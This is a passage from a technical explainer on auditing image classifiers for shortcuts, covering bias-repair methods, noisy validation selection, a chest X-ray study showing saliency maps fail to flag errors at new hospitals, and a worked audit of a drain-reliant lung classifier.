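| RR-ClArC | 79.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
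| Counterfactual distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual distillation was best in six of the nine comparisons, four of which are in the table. However, it had the considerable advantage of an unbiased teacher, and Bender had helped to develop the method. Reweighting was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse pictures the network had already memorised.

The shortcut could remain even when average accuracy improved. The repaired smile classifier still classified only 51.2% of its worst group correctly. For the asymmetric tissue data, distillation left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

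### Why biased validation data misleads

Ordinary accuracy on biased validation pictures favors networks that follow the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore used average group accuracy to select among most of the repaired networks, but each rare group had only two validation pictures, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In the symmetric datasets, a single rare picture could change the average by 12.5 points.

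The result then depends heavily on luck. A network that classifies pictures from both rare groups correctly half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right and so looks much better than it is. This problem is worst for methods with many settings to try, because they produce more candidates.

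Wrong group labels led to a worse choice of network. With SpRAy's labels for the symmetric smile data, the chosen RR-ClArC network reached an average group accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 68.7% with the correct labels. Another of the 20 best RR-ClArC candidates on the validation data would have done about as well as the network chosen with correct labels, so the repair had worked and the error was in the selection.

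### Heatmaps as warnings at a new hospital

A hospital might also hope to use heatmaps after deployment to notice when a prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this use on 25,554 X-rays. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on NIH images, then tested both on other NIH images and on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Each X-ray had 12 possible findings, or eight at Stanford, so there were 303,768 decisions per network.

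They summarised each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment:

E = share of the attribution inside the chest region / share of the image covered by that region

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 1.6. A uniform map has an E of 1. Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues wrote down three predictions: that maps would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that maps would be less concentrated for false alarms than for correct findings, and that adding E to the network's confidence would help detect errors.

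The first prediction held for DenseNet-121 in comparisons of maps for the same finding, but not for the transformer, whose maps shifted in both directions. The table gives the AUC of each score for separating DenseNet-121's correct positive findings from its false alarms. Confidence here is the distance from the decision threshold. The last row adds E to a detector that combines this distance with how consistently the network scores an image and its mirror image.

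| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment E | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding E to the confidence detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

For both networks and all three sites, the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding E made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. Maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence at the NIH, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi concentration was associated with correct findings. LIME and SHAP showed the same shift between the two sites, so using another saliency method wouldn't have exposed the problem.

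The result makes sense, because a false alarm about a lung usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease. For DenseNet-121, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat the heatmap as a second opinion. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map M (up to a constant factor) satisfies

Σ M = HW (z − b)

where H and W are the map's height and width, z is the score for the finding and b is a constant. The map only shows how the score is distributed over the image.

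Enrichment is a coarse measure. It cannot distinguish a heatmap that highlights a collapsed lung from one that highlights a chest drain, because both lie inside the chest region. Chapagai and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, or whether disagreement between methods predicts errors. Some of the NIH "errors" are probably label mistakes, since the labels were extracted automatically from reports. Still, the study is strong evidence against treating a plausible heatmap as a sign that an individual finding is correct.

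### A worked audit

One example is the network that Weng and colleagues trained to detect collapsed lungs, using positive images that all contained a drain. The explanations in step 2 and the thresholds in step 3 are invented, but the results in steps 4 and 5 are real.

1. **State the expected feature.** A radiologist writes down that the network should use the edge of the collapsed lung and the empty space around it, and should ignore the drain. This can't exclude shortcuts that the radiologist hasn't thought of.

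2. **Run both methods on many images.** Suppose the heatmaps mark the affected side of the chest, while the counterfactuals expand the lung and erase the drain. The methods agree on the location, but neither separates the lung from the drain. Looking at many images makes a rare shortcut easier to find, but can't exclude an error that both methods share.

3. **Write down a prediction.** If the network relies on the drain, adding one should raise the predicted probability by at least 0.10 on average, and removing one should lower it by at least 0.10. The same edits should change the average output of a network trained on balanced data by no more than 0.03. Fixing these numbers in advance prevents the auditor from explaining away an awkward result, which is a real temptation given how plausible the failed hypotheses about Atari agents had seemed. It doesn't make the thresholds correct.

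4. **Intervene, with a control.** Adding a drain raised the output by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The two edits raised the balanced network's output by 0.02 and 0.01. The first part of the prediction holds and the second fails. The network responds to an added drain, but the auditor can't claim that it needs one. Other evidence may have kept the output high, or the generator may have left traces of the drain behind. The control makes a general editing artefact less likely, but can't exclude one to which only the biased network responds.

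5. **Test on shifted data.** The AUC was 0.98 on images with the training bias and 0.65 on images where drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. The balanced network reached only 0.71 on the same images, so most of the apparent loss was performance that neither network could achieve without the drain's help. The auditor should also report accuracy for each of the four groups, with enough images in each. At an accuracy of 80%, 100 images give a standard error of 4 percentage points.

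A model's accuracy may fall on data from another hospital for a simpler reason than a shortcut. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, because its decision threshold did not suit the Stanford images. It still ranked those images well, with an AUC of 0.83. Good results at another hospital also cannot rule out a shortcut that works at both.
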